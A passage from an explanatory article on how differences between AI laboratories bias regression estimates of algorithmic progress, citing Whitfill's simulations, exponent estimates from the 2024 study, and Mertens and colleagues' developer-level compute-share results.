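S is the covariance between ln D and a laboratory's efficiency relative to the average for its date. V is the variance of ln D after removing its trend over time. If V is 1 and S is −0.5, the estimated exponent is half its true value. The more closely dataset size follows date, the smaller V is and the more a given S biases the estimate. The overlap between compute and date therefore increases the bias caused by differences between laboratories.

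The bias could go in either direction. Laboratories with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make S positive. The regression would then overestimate the effect of data and underestimate progress in methods. Or a laboratory with better methods may be able to lead the field without a huge dataset, which would make S negative and lead the regression to overestimate progress.

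Whitfill simulated how large the error could be, using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The regression estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and efficiency was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ in efficiency, which Whitfill had to assume.

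Some evidence suggests that the real bias makes progress look too fast. Controlled experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the range of model sizes in their data. Still, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, concedes in his Epoch AI review that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

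Adding a constant for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues did, removes the average differences between developers but not the differences within each one. On average, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

The results of Mertens and colleagues also show why a compute share should be reported with the period and the pair of models it covers. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, far more than the 46 percent in the worked example. Between the top models of their first and last periods, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods contributed a factor of 7.5. On a log scale, compute accounts for 81 percent of the two combined.

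However, their first top model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, even though OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart. At the usual 4.5-fold a year, compute would have grown only about 11-fold in that time, and compute's share would be 55 percent. The shared progress of 7.5-fold is about 3.5-fold a year, the same as in the worked example with k = 0.20.

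The most reliable solution would be to train old and new recipes at several scales, so that compute no longer depends on the developer's methods. Few organisations can afford this near the frontier. The next best option is to estimate the elasticity within model families first and then use the growth identity, because the elasticity estimate then doesn't depend on the date.
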